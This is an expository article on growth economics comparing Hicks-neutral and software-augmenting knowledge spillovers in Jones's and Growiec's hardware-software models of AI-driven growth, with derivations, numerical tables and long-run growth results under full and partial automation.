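# Software-augmenting and Hicks-neutral knowledge spillovers in models of AI-driven growth

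## What is a knowledge spillover in a model of research and growth?

In growth economics, a knowledge spillover is the effect of existing knowledge on how much new knowledge a given research effort yields. The effect can be positive, as when a chemist starts from a method that someone else worked out decades ago, or negative, as when earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. In most models where research drives growth, the spillover is a single exponent, and its value largely determines whether growth speeds up, holds steady or dies away.

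These models try to explain why income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for about 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). More machines cannot explain this on their own, because each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers stays the same. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, instead attributes growth mainly to better instructions for combining raw materials. For example, a hundred years earlier the only visual use of iron oxide was as a pigment. By 1990 manufacturers were coating plastic tape with it to make video cassettes, because people had learned more about what to do with the same material.

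Unlike most goods, instructions are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all run the same spreadsheet program, which somebody had to write only once. Romer distinguished designs from skills. A skill such as the ability to add belongs to a particular person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Anyone can copy a design for almost nothing, and it outlives its inventor. The knowledge stock, written A, is the accumulated body of such ideas.

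Because knowledge is nonrival, a firm can double its output by building an identical factory and hiring identical workers, without inventing the product again. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and doubling the knowledge as well more than doubles it. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive. With 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive to make in the same factory. Doubling the engineering, factories and workers together would therefore triple the total storage produced.

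Knowledge "spills over" because inventors cannot keep all the benefits of an idea to themselves. A patent stops competitors from selling the patented device, but they can still read the patent and use what they learn to design a different device. In Romer's model, every researcher can use the entire stock of knowledge for free.

### The ideas production function

An ideas production function gives the flow of new knowledge from research inputs and existing knowledge. The form that most later work builds on goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

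dA/dt = c · A^j · L^λ

The left side is the amount of new knowledge per year. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 percent more, perhaps because several laboratories pursue the same result. Jones and Williams treat this as a congestion externality, meaning that each research project makes the others less productive.

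The exponent j measures the spillover. Jones's papers write it as φ, but that letter and θ have other uses in models with more than one research input, so the name "Jones exponent" and the letter j are safer. Suppose that the knowledge stock quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same:

- With j = 0.5, the researchers produce twice as many new ideas per year as before. Economists call this "standing on shoulders", after Newton's remark about giants.
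- With j = 0, they produce exactly as many as before, and past discoveries neither help nor hinder.
- With j = −0.5, they produce half as many. This is "fishing out": the pond holds fewer fish, and the ones that remain are harder to catch.

Both effects can operate at once, and j measures their net effect. Klüppel and Knott's *Are ideas being fished out?* estimates that knowledge production in US firms rises with the existing stock, while Jones's 2021 interpretation of productivity data for the whole US economy implies a j of about −2.

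Fishing out is a stronger claim than the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, which usually concerns proportional improvements. In the example with j = 0.5, quadrupling the stock of knowledge only doubles the number of ideas researchers produce per year, so knowledge grows at half its former percentage rate. For any j below 1, the percentage rate falls as the stock grows. Earlier knowledge can therefore help researchers produce more ideas even as each further one percent improvement becomes harder to achieve.

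### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

Romer's own equation was simpler. Research output was the product of a constant, the human capital in research (roughly, the number of researchers weighted by their education) and the knowledge stock. In the notation above, both λ and j equal 1. Dividing both sides by A shows what this implies:

growth rate of A = c · L

A constant number of researchers then generates exponential growth at a constant rate indefinitely. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Setting j = 1 made the algebra tractable, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. If they were, the model would predict a slowdown, and Romer left that question to empirical work.

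If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, then doubling their number should double the growth rate, and a steadily growing population should produce ever faster growth, which economists call a scale effect. But in a companion paper, Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while growth rates showed no upward trend. The same mismatch appears within single technologies such as computer chips, where research effort rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and the 2010s, yet transistor density kept growing at about 35 percent a year.

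Older history gives some support to the scale effect, but no reason to prefer Romer's value of j. Jones (1998) acknowledges in *Growth* that growth accelerated along with population over the many thousands of years before the twentieth century, but a model with j below 1 also fits that record.

Jones's remedy was to keep Romer's framework and let j be less than 1. A rival group of models from the late 1990s kept j = 1 and removed the scale effect in another way. In these models, the number of product lines grows in proportion to population, so the number of researchers working on each line stays constant. Jones objected that this works only if the proportion is exact. If the number of lines rises more slowly than population, the scale effect returns. If it rises faster, long-run growth depends on population growth, as it does in Jones's model. The objection has force but does not refute the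 rival models, since the condition might hold. Still, they need two conditions to hold exactly, j = 1 and proportional growth in product lines, while Jones's model needs no such exact condition.

### Long-run growth when j is below 1

The long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. Dividing the ideas production function by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, g:

g = c · L^λ · A^(j−1)

For g to be constant, the right-hand side must be constant. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the term L^λ grows at rate λn. Since j is below 1, the term A^(j−1) shrinks, at rate (1−j)g. The two must cancel, so λn = (1−j)g, and therefore:

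g = λn / (1−j)

Suppose λ = 1, the population grows 1 percent a year, and a constant share of it works in research. If j = 0.5, knowledge grows at 1/(1−0.5), or 2 percent a year. It grows 1 percent a year if j = 0, and a third of a percent if j = −2. Growth tends towards the rate given by this formula whether it starts above or below it. If knowledge grows faster than this rate, A becomes larger relative to the research workforce, further improvements become harder to find, and growth slows back to the formula's rate.

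The formula gives ever higher growth rates as j approaches 1. It does not apply when j equals 1, because growth then accelerates for as long as the population grows. If j is above 1, knowledge would become infinite in finite time even with a fixed number of researchers.

Models with j below 1 are called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from deliberate research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. More research still raises the knowledge stock. If a country permanently doubles the share of its people who do research, then with j = 0.5 and λ = 1 its knowledge stock eventually becomes four times what it would otherwise have been. Growth is faster during the transition and then returns to 2 percent.

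If the population stops growing, knowledge keeps accumulating, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Suppose that j = 0.5, λ = 1, and knowledge is growing at 2 percent a year when the number of researchers becomes constant. Solving the equation with the starting stock set to 1 gives A = (1 + 0.01t)², where t is in years. After 100 years, the stock has quadrupled and growth has fallen to 1 percent a year. After 300 years, the stock is 16 times its starting level and growth is 0.5 percent a year. If growth had stayed at 2 percent, the stock would have been about 400 times its starting level by then.

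The formula describes an economy's long-run state, which may be far from its current one. Jones (2021) attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from longer education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, and none of these gains can continue forever. The dependence on population also assumes that only people do research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, stress that population no longer limits growth once AI can substitute for human workers, because a society can then expand its workforce by investing.

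### Two inputs instead of one

When machines take part in research, a model needs a rule for how they combine with people. The central concept is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which producers increase their use of one input relative to the other when its relative price falls by one percent. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs are used in fixed proportions, as with trucks and drivers, since a second truck is useless without a second driver. An infinite elasticity means that one input can always replace the other at a fixed rate.

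The standard formula for the cases in between is the constant-elasticity production function. For machines K and labour L it reads:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε−1)/ε

Here Y is output, a is the weight on machines, and ε is the elasticity of substitution. When ε is exactly 1, the formula turns into K^a · L^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas function. Suppose that a laboratory has one unit of labour, that the two inputs have equal weight, and that the director keeps buying machines:

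| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never reaches 2, however many machines the laboratory owns. When ε is below 1, ρ is negative, so the machine term K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, and the remaining labour term sets a ceiling on output. The ceiling rises only if the laboratory hires more people or makes its people more productive. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling, although at exactly 1 each additional machine adds less and less.

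*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, puts the current economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1. Trammell and Korinek therefore regard labour, the scarcer input, as the bottleneck, and expect growth to accelerate radically if AI pushes the elasticity above 1.

Improvements in technology can enter such a function in different places. A Hicks-neutral improvement multiplies all output, giving Y = T · F(K, L). It raises the productivity of machines and labour by the same proportion, so a producer has no reason to change the mix if prices stay the same. A factor-augmenting improvement multiplies one input inside the function. Labour-augmenting technology, for example, gives Y = F(K, h·L), where doubling h has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce.

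Where knowledge enters the production function matters most when the elasticity of substitution is low. In the laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of each input, a Hicks-neutral improvement by a factor of 100 raises output from 1 to 100. A labour-augmenting improvement by the same factor raises it only to 1.98, because the single machine becomes the bottleneck.

### Growth from machines alone

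Lasting growth does not always require new knowledge. Suppose that output is proportional to the number of machines, Y = b·K, with b constant. If society reinvests a share s of output in new machines and a share d of existing machines wears out each year, then:

dK/dt = s·b·K − d·K

Dividing by K gives a growth rate of s·b − d, which is the saving rate times output per machine, minus depreciation. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, traces versions of this model to the 1940s and lists a 1990 paper by Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli among its revivals.

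Adding machines can sustain growth even if output is not proportional to machines from the start, as long as output per machine settles at a high enough level as machines multiply. In the last column of the table, where the elasticity is 2, output per machine falls from 1 to about 0.27, but it never drops below 0.25. With a saving rate of 30 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the long-run growth rate is 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 2.5 percent a year, with a constant workforce and no new ideas. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per machine falls towards zero, and growth of this kind eventually stops.

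### Which input does knowledge improve?

Romer deliberately left machines out of the research equation. Research relies heavily on educated people and existing knowledge, and Romer turned that plausible observation into a specification, which he calls extreme, where nothing else enters. He accordingly justified the spillover in terms of people, arguing that an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because there is more knowledge to draw on. When people are the only other input, it makes little difference whether knowledge improves the researchers or the research, because a power of A multiplies a power of L in both cases.

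Actual research also uses microscopes, particle accelerators and data centres. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimate from spending at US universities that capital accounts for between 3 and 20 percent of research costs, depending on the scientific field, and they find that research in deep learning is considerably more capital-intensive. Their ideas production function has both inputs:

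dA/dt = B · K^β · L^γ · A^θ

K and L are now the capital and labour used in research, B is a constant, and β and γ have the same role for these inputs as λ had for researchers alone. The factor A^θ multiplies everything, as in Jones's equation, so the spillover is Hicks-neutral. Knowledge could instead make only one of the inputs more productive. In the economist Jakub Growiec's hardware–software framework, it is the input that processes information.

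## When do the two forms of spillover differ?

Hicks-neutral and software-augmenting spillovers describe the same research process when research has only one input or when its inputs combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, because changing an exponent turns one form into the other. They differ only when research needs two inputs that cannot easily replace each other. Growiec's framework assumes two such inputs but does not divide them in the usual way.

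### Hardware and software

Economists usually divide inputs into capital and labour. Growiec (2019), in *The Hardware–Software Model*, proposed a different pair. Making anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. Whatever performs the action is the hardware input, X, and whatever supplies the instructions is the software input, S. Output depends on both:

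Output = F(X, S)

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, count human muscle as hardware, along with machines and physical computers. They count human thinking as software, along with computer programs. The software input is therefore much broader than "software" in everyday use, and before the digital computer it consisted almost entirely of human thought. For example, a chemist supplies software when deciding which compound to try next and hardware when shaking the flask.

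Machines can replace people within either input. In *Industry 4.0?* (2023), Growiec gives the examples of an excavator, which replaces the muscle power of a man with a shovel, and Microsoft Excel, which replaces an office clerk's mental arithmetic. Growiec counts only the spreadsheet as automation and calls the replacement of muscle "mechanisation".

Growiec also describes software as "disembodied". A reader of *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec's online plain-language summary, objected that instructions always have some physical embodiment, but added that the framework needs only that the same instructions could have the same effect in a different object, such as a chip instead of a brain.

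In the simplest version of the framework, the two inputs are sums:

X = ζN + K

S = A · (hN + ψχK)

N is the number of people, ζ (zeta) is the physical work each contributes, and K is the stock of machines, including computers. In the formula for software, h is the average skill of the people, χ (chi) is the share of K made up of computers, and ψ (psi) measures how well programs perform their tasks. Computers enter both formulas, so buying more of them adds both hardware and capacity to run programs. The product A·ψ is what programs achieve per unit of computing power, so it is the framework's counterpart to algorithm quality.

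The knowledge stock A multiplies both human thinking and programs, because a person and a computer can follow the same method. The part in brackets is the software input before knowledge improves it. We write this as s (not the saving rate), so S = A·s. Knowledge does not multiply hardware. If engineers design a machine that carries twice the load, Growiec and colleagues count this as more hardware, because in their view physical work can increase only in quantity, not in quality.

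In the special case where machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, output is F(K, A·h·N), the standard function of capital and labour with labour-augmenting technology.

Hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Neither actions nor instructions produce anything alone. Growiec and colleagues allow for a little substitution, since a producer can sometimes make up for less efficient code by using more resources. Within each input, however, people and machines are substitutes, because an action or instruction should have the same result whether a person or a machine supplies it.

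This substitution can fail for a whole task even if it holds for every step that machines can do. Suppose a task has two steps, and a program can do one but only a person can do the other. The program and the person are then complements, and more computing power soon stops helping. They become substitutes once a program can do both steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a more recent restatement of the framework, allows for both partial automation, as in the first case, and full automation, as in the second.

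### Two equations for research

Research also needs hardware and software. From here on, X and s stand for the amounts used in research, and Φ (capital phi) is the function that turns them into new knowledge.

Growiec has used two versions of the research equation. *What Will Drive Global Economic Growth in the Digital Age?* (2023) has a Hicks-neutral spillover:

dA/dt = A^θ · Φ(X, A·s)

*Industry 4.0?*, which modifies that model, has a software-augmenting spillover:

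dA/dt = Φ(X, A^φ·s)

Growiec made the change, arguing that a neutral spillover also improves hardware and that the laws of thermodynamics limit how much hardware can improve. *Industry 4.0?* also subtracts a term for lost or obsolete knowledge, but this does not affect the comparison.

In the neutral equation, A appears twice. The A inside the function is the ordinary contribution of knowledge to software, as in a factory, and the A^θ outside it is the spillover. In the software-only equation, A appears once, so φ combines the ordinary contribution and the spillover. If research uses knowledge exactly as a factory does, there is no spillover, which means θ = 0 in the neutral equation and φ = 1 in the software-only equation.

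### One input

In the model of Jones, researchers are the only input, and their output can be written in two ways:

c · A^j · L^λ = c · (A^(j/λ) · L)^λ

On the left side, knowledge multiplies research output, while on the right it multiplies the researchers. Suppose that j and λ are both 0.5 and that knowledge quadruples. On the left, research output doubles. On the right, each researcher does the work of four, but because of duplication, four times the effort yields only twice the ideas. The two sides are equal for every value of A and L, so no data on researchers and their output could distinguish the two readings. If λ is 1, the exponents are also the same.

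*Industry 4.0?* describes the spillover in Jones's paper, and in the literature that followed it, as Hicks-neutral, which matches the way economists write the equation, with a power of A in front. This is a later reading of the model, because Hicks neutrality concerns the relative productivity of two or more inputs and Jones's equation has only one. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, point out that most models of growth through research also have only one input. One could just as well read Jones's equation as a software-only equation for a world where hardware never runs short.

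Newer models can have the same ambiguity. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, follows Jones and has one equation for the efficiency of computer hardware and another for algorithm quality. It uses total research investment as the input in each to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. A model of this kind does not specify which research input knowledge improves.

### Two inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function

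Now let research use hardware and software in a Cobb–Douglas function with constant returns, Φ(X, S) = X^β · S^(1−β). The neutral equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^θ · X^β · (A·s)^(1−β) = A^(θ+1−β) · X^β · s^(1−β)

The software-only equation becomes:

dA/dt = X^β · (A^φ·s)^(1−β) = A^(φ(1−β)) · X^β · s^(1−β)

The two equations differ only in the exponent on A, and they are identical when φ = 1 + θ/(1−β). Any neutral spillover therefore has an exact software-only equivalent. With β = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, the equivalent φ is 1.625, and the total exponent on A is 1.3 in both equations.

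This works because a Cobb–Douglas function has no bottlenecks, so a large enough improvement in software can make up for a lack of improvement in hardware, whatever the quantities of each. The same property makes the two forms hard to separate statistically when the elasticity of substitution is close to one. In one of Growiec, McAdam and Mućk's estimates for US research between 1968 and 2019, the elasticity between capital and labour was 0.99, and labour productivity in research grew by −1.3 percent a year. The standard error of that growth rate was about 31 percentage points, too large to tell whether productivity rose or fell. Their preferred estimates, which let the productivity of research capital move in long waves, have an elasticity of 0.76 to 0.79. In these, labour productivity grows by 1.1 percent a year, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

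### An elasticity below one

Growiec assumes that research has constant returns to scale, so that multiplying both inputs by any number m multiplies the output by m as well:

m · Φ(X, S) = Φ(m·X, m·S)

Since m can be any number, it can be A^θ. Putting A^θ in place of m and A·s in place of S gives:

A^θ · Φ(X, A·s) = Φ(A^θ·X, A^(1+θ)·s)

The right side is the neutral equation rewritten to show how knowledge affects each input. Knowledge multiplies software by A^(1+θ) and hardware by A^θ. In the software-only equation, it multiplies software by A^φ and does not affect hardware. A fair comparison requires φ = 1 + θ, so that software improves equally in both. The forms then differ only in the factor A^θ on hardware. If θ = 0 and φ = 1, they are identical at any elasticity.

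If θ = 0.5 and knowledge quadruples, a neutral spillover lets one telescope do the work of two. With a software-only spillover, the telescope still does the work of one, but astronomers have better ideas about where to point it. If θ = −0.5, a neutral spillover from the same increase in knowledge halves what a telescope contributes to new discoveries. This could describe a field where each discovery requires a larger instrument than the last, and the software-only equation cannot represent it.

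With an elasticity below one, the factor on hardware can change the result completely. Take the laboratory from the previous section, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, and give it one unit of hardware and one unit of s. At A = 1 it produces one unit of new knowledge per year in every case. Once A has risen to 100, it produces:

| Exponents | Neutral spillover | Software-only spillover |
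|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5, φ = 1.5 | 19.8 | 1.998 |
| θ = 0, φ = 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| θ = −0.5, φ = 0.5 | 0.198 | 1.82 |

In the top row, research is almost ten times as productive with the neutral spillover as with the software-only one. In the bottom row, a hundredfold increase in knowledge cuts research output by four fifths under one form and raises it by four fifths under the other.

Changing φ cannot remove the disagreement. However large φ is, software-only research with one unit of hardware never produces more than two units of new knowledge per year, because hardware becomes the bottleneck. The neutral version with θ = 0.5 has no such limit. In the bottom row, a φ of about −0.48 would reproduce the neutral figure of 0.198, but doubling the laboratory's hardware would then raise output by 98 percent in the neutral version and by only 5 percent in the software-only version, where software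 would be the scarce input.

The gap also depends on how strict the bottleneck is. With an elasticity of 0.8, closer to the estimates for US research, the ceiling for software-only research is 16 instead of 2, and the figures in the top row become 53.3 and 8.3. The gap almost vanishes if hardware is plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a million units of hardware, the laboratory would produce about 2,000 units of new knowledge under the neutral spillover and 1,998 under the software-only one. The choice between the two forms matters most when instructions are abundant and laboratories or computers are scarce.

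One can still summarise separate improvements in hardware and software as a single neutral number. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk calculate this number for US research, and note that one cannot recover the separate improvements from it. In the example laboratory, output of 1.98 could come from software that is 100 times as productive with unchanged hardware, or from both inputs being 1.98 times as productive. A neutral productivity figure calculated from data is therefore no evidence that the spillover was neutral.

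The results above assume constant returns to scale. Growiec and colleagues justify this assumption for production in general by arguing that an identical second factory doubles output. The argument is weaker for research, because added research can duplicate existing work. If doubling both inputs multiplies new knowledge by 2^λ, with λ below 1, the same algebra multiplies hardware by A^(θ/λ), and the matching exponent becomes φ = 1 + θ/λ. With λ = 0.5, a θ of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of 2 instead of 1.5. The neutral form still differs from the software-only form only in its effect on hardware, but the difference is larger.

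### From the Jones exponent to θ and φ

Most published estimates and assumptions about spillovers are for the Jones exponent j in equations with a single input. Using them in a model with two inputs requires knowing which input limits research.

If software is the bottleneck, extra hardware adds nothing, and new knowledge is simply proportional to the software input. The neutral equation shrinks to a constant times A^θ·A·s, or A^(1+θ)·s, and the software-only equation to a constant times A^φ·s. If hardware is the bottleneck, new knowledge is proportional to A^θ·X in the neutral case and to X alone in the software-only case. The exponent on A in each of these expressions is j:

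| Bottleneck | Neutral spillover | Software-only spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Software | j = 1 + θ | j = φ |
| Hardware | j = θ | j = 0 |

If neither input is a strict bottleneck, j lies between the two values in its column. For example, j is 1 + θ − β in the Cobb–Douglas case with a neutral spillover.

The researchers in Jones's model mainly contribute thought, so the natural translation uses the row for software. A j of 0.5 then corresponds to θ = −0.5 or φ = 0.5, and Jones's value of about −2 for the US economy corresponds to θ = −3 or φ = −2. These translations no longer apply when the bottleneck changes. Suppose an economist correctly estimates j = 0.5 while human thought is scarce, and machines then make thought abundant. The exponent falls to −0.5 if the spillover is neutral and to 0 if it is software-only. The economist cannot tell from the original estimate which will happen.

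The sign of a spillover depends on the convention. Jones counts a j of 0.5 as a positive spillover. *Industry 4.0?* treats φ = 1 as the case without spillovers, so it counts a φ of 0.5 as negative, although the two values give the same equation when software is the bottleneck. Jones is asking whether knowledge helps research at all, while Growiec's question is whether it helps research more than it helps ordinary production. Both would call an exponent below zero "fishing out".

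Growiec writes φ for the exponent in both research equations, so the same value of φ can represent opposite assumptions about whether research benefits from knowledge more or less than production does. After two papers with the software-only form, Growiec returned to the neutral form, with an exponent between 0 and 1, in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (2025), a set of lecture slides. In the slides, φ = 0.5 means θ = 0.5, which corresponds to a software-only exponent of 1.5. In *Industry 4.0?*, φ = 0.5 is the software-only exponent, which corresponds to θ = −0.5. The slides also present hardware-augmenting technical change as an optional addition to the model, but by the identity above, any θ above zero already builds some of it into research.

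Other models use different conventions. *GATE* puts a minus sign in front of its spillover exponents, so a larger printed value means a weaker spillover. It also uses S for algorithm quality instead of the software input. The equation of Besiroglu and colleagues has A^θ in front, as in Growiec's neutral form, but does not also multiply labour by A, so their θ is the total exponent on knowledge. In Growiec's neutral equation with Cobb–Douglas inputs, that total would be θ + 1 − β.

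## What growth follows if knowledge multiplies all research output?

When θ is between 0 and 1, the economy in Growiec's neutral-spillover model eventually grows at the capital-driven rate, whether or not machines can do all the thinking. Automation helps the economy reach that rate sooner but does not raise it. When θ is zero or negative, growth stays below that rate as long as production needs human thought.

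The model comes from Growiec's 2023 paper on growth in the digital age. With the notation simplified, it has three equations:

Y = F(K, A·s)

dA/dt = A^θ · Φ(K, A·s)

dK/dt = v·Y − d·K

The first equation describes production, the second research, and the third the stock of machines. Society reinvests a share v of output, and a share d of machines wears out each year. The symbol for the saving rate is now v because s stands for the software input before knowledge improves it. The population is constant, so as machines multiply, human muscle becomes negligible and K can stand for all hardware. Fixed shares of people and machines work in research. F and Φ absorb these shares and other constants, so s can differ between the production and research equations.

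Hardware and software are complements, so each function has a ceiling. With unlimited software, K machines produce b·K of output. In research they produce m·K of new knowledge, before the spillover multiplies it. Since output can never exceed b·K, machines can never grow faster than the capital-driven rate:

G = v·b − d

We assume G is positive. Automation affects only s. Under full automation, computers can supply all the software, so s grows in proportion to K. Under partial automation, people must still do some essential thinking, and their number limits s, so s is constant in the long run.

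### Full automation

Suppose that machines can do every task in both production and research, so that s = u·K for some constant u. Constant returns to scale allow us to take K outside the function:

Y = F(K, A·u·K) = K · F(1, A·u)

As knowledge accumulates, F(1, A·u) approaches b. Output approaches b·K, so output and machines both grow at the rate G. Knowledge raises output per machine, but once that is close to b, more knowledge adds almost nothing.

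The research equation simplifies in the same way:

dA/dt = A^θ · K · Φ(1, A·u) → m · A^θ · K

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of m·K·A^(θ−1). This rate is constant only if the growth of K offsets the decline of A^(θ−1), as in the derivation of Jones's formula. Knowledge therefore grows at G/(1−θ). With θ = 0.5, it grows twice as fast as machines, and with θ = −1, half as fast. Output grows at G in both cases, because this result requires only that knowledge keep increasing. If θ = 1, the growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially, and output still grows at G.

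The derivation does not determine the size of G. Growiec and colleagues expect output under full automation to grow as fast as computing power, which would mean 20 to 30 percent a year if Moore's law continued. That figure extrapolates a past trend, whereas in the model computers are a fixed share of all machines, so their growth depends on saving and on output per machine. The ceiling b is also very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.83, which Growiec and colleagues chose to fit US data, unlimited software would raise output per unit of hardware to roughly 60 times its 1968–2019 average. With an elasticity of 0.6 and the same weights, unlimited software would raise it to only about 3.4 times that average.

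### Partial automation with a positive spillover

Now suppose that people remain essential to both production and research, so s is constant, and that θ is between 0 and 1. One might expect human thought to hold growth back. To see why it does not, divide the research equation by A:

growth rate of A = A^θ · Φ(K/A, s)

If knowledge only kept pace with machines, K/A would be constant, and the growth rate of knowledge would rise with A^θ without limit. Machines can never grow faster than G, so knowledge must eventually pull ahead, and the ratio of knowledge to machines then rises forever. The software input A·s becomes abundant relative to hardware, even though the number of people supplying the thought is constant. Hardware is then the bottleneck in both sectors:

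Y → b·K

dA/dt → m · A^θ · K

These are the same equations as under full automation. Output grows at rate G and knowledge at rate G/(1−θ). Since the second rate is higher, knowledge does grow faster than machines.

Automating research therefore brings the economy to the growth rate G sooner but does not change G. While human thought is scarce, laboratories cannot fully use their equipment because they lack ideas about what to do with it. Computers that can do the thinking remove this shortage at once. Without them, the economy must wait until knowledge makes its researchers productive enough. If automation brings the economy to G thirty years earlier, the economy stays thirty years ahead, with more machines and more knowledge at every later date than it would otherwise have had.

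This happens because a neutral spillover makes research hardware more productive. By the identity in the previous section, A^θ·Φ(K, A·s) equals Φ(A^θ·K, A^(1+θ)·s), so a laboratory's existing equipment yields more discoveries as knowledge grows. Without the factor A^θ on hardware, new knowledge could never exceed m·K per year, and knowledge could at best keep pace with hardware. In this model the improvement applies only to research hardware, but Growiec also considers a variant where knowledge improves hardware in production, which makes growth explosive in most cases.

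If the spillover is positive, the share of income that people earn falls towards zero, even though production would stop without them. This happens because the two inputs are complements, so income goes disproportionately to the scarce one, which here is hardware. Economists usually associate such a decline with full automation.

Oddly, growth in the model can also reach the capital-driven rate without computers. Human scientists with microscopes would eventually reach that rate as long as society kept building microscopes. Growiec considers a positive θ less realistic and takes θ = 0 as the baseline.

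Jones's evidence is another reason to doubt that θ = 0.5. As long as human thought is the bottleneck in research, that value corresponds to a Jones exponent of 1.5. Jones argued that the exponent is below 1, which would make θ negative. In a model with researchers alone, an exponent above 1 makes knowledge infinite in finite time. Growiec's model avoids this only because research eventually runs short of hardware.

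### Partial automation with θ = 0

If θ = 0 and people are still essential in both sectors, the long-run outcome depends on x, the ratio of knowledge to machines:

growth rate of A = Φ(1/x, s)

growth rate of K = v·F(1, x·s) − d

The growth rate of knowledge falls as x rises, because each unit of knowledge has fewer research machines to work with. The growth rate of machines rises with x, because more knowledge makes each machine more productive. The two rates are equal at only one value of x. The economy moves toward this value, because machines grow faster than knowledge when x is above it and slower when x is below it. Knowledge, machines and output then all grow at the same rate. This rate is below G, because x is finite and output per machine never reaches b.

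Neither knowledge nor machines could sustain this path alone. If the stock of knowledge were fixed, each additional machine would add less output, until saving only replaced the machines that wore out. If the stock of machines were fixed, research would produce at most m·K of new knowledge per year, so the percentage growth of knowledge would shrink as its stock grew. When both accumulate, new knowledge keeps machines productive, and new machines keep researchers productive. Growiec (2022), in *R&D Capital*, calls this a dual engine of growth and shows that it can sustain exponential growth without population growth. In Jones's model, that was impossible with an exponent below 1 because there were no research machines to accumulate.

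Growiec and colleagues expect growth in such an economy to stay near today's 2 to 3 percent or be slightly higher, but the equations alone imply only that growth is steady and lower than G.

The path also has a scale effect, the feature that Jones criticised in Romer's model. Doubling the population doubles s, which raises both growth rates at any given x and makes growth permanently faster, though less than twice as fast. The effect is weaker than in Romer's model, where steady population growth makes growth accelerate indefinitely. Here, growth would only rise towards G, which makes the scale effect harder to reject using historical data.

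The result also requires θ to be exactly zero. If θ is slightly positive, output growth eventually reaches G, and if it is slightly negative, growth eventually fades. Jones made a similar objection to Romer's exponent of exactly 1. Growiec has a better defence than Romer did, since θ = 0 means that factories and laboratories use knowledge in the same way, which is a natural starting point. The distinction may also have little practical importance. With θ = 0.01 and knowledge growing at 2 percent a year, the spillover would take about 3,500 years to double research productivity, which is too slow to affect any usable forecast.

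### Partial automation with a negative spillover

Growiec restricts θ to values from 0 to 1 in this model, so the published results do not cover negative spillovers. The derivation is short. Research has a ceiling when software is the scarce input, just as it does when hardware is scarce. If q is the most new knowledge that a unit of software can yield with unlimited hardware, then:

growth rate of A ≤ q · s · A^θ

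When s is constant and θ is negative, the right side falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates. Adding machines cannot prevent this, because the limit already assumes unlimited hardware.

Production slows down too. With knowledge growing ever more slowly, the stock of machines settles into a fixed ratio to knowledge, where saving does little more than replace worn-out machines. Output then grows in proportion to knowledge. With K/A constant, the research equation becomes a constant times A^(1+θ). If the stock of knowledge starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is r, the solution is:

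A = (1 − θ·r·t)^(−1/θ)

Since θ is negative, the expression in brackets rises with time. For θ = −0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent, A = (1 + 0.01t)², which is the path we found for a Jones exponent of 0.5 and a constant number of researchers. With θ = −3, which corresponds to Jones's estimate of about −2 for the exponent in the US economy, growth falls from 2 percent to 0.3 percent within a century.

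Knowledge still increases without limit on these paths. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argue that growth theory should treat such paths as regular too, and they obtain them from Jones's model with a constant population. They count growth as regular if the percentage decline in the growth rate is proportional to the growth rate itself. Here, the factor of proportionality is the absolute value of θ. With θ = −0.5, growth of 2 percent a year declines by 1 percent of its value the following year, to 1.98 percent. The decline slows as growth slows, so output never stops rising.

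If machines can do everything, the long-run growth rate of output under a negative spillover (θ < 0) rises from zero to G. Knowledge grows more slowly, at G/(1−θ). The increase in output growth comes from automating production. Once computers can supply all the thinking in factories and offices, output grows in proportion to machines even if discoveries become rare.

### Research without machines

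Growiec also considers a version of the model where research uses no physical capital. All the hardware in research is then the physical work of the researchers, a constant R:

dA/dt = A^θ · Φ(R, A·s)

Knowledge makes the software input grow without limit while R stays fixed, so hardware becomes the bottleneck:

dA/dt → m · R · A^θ

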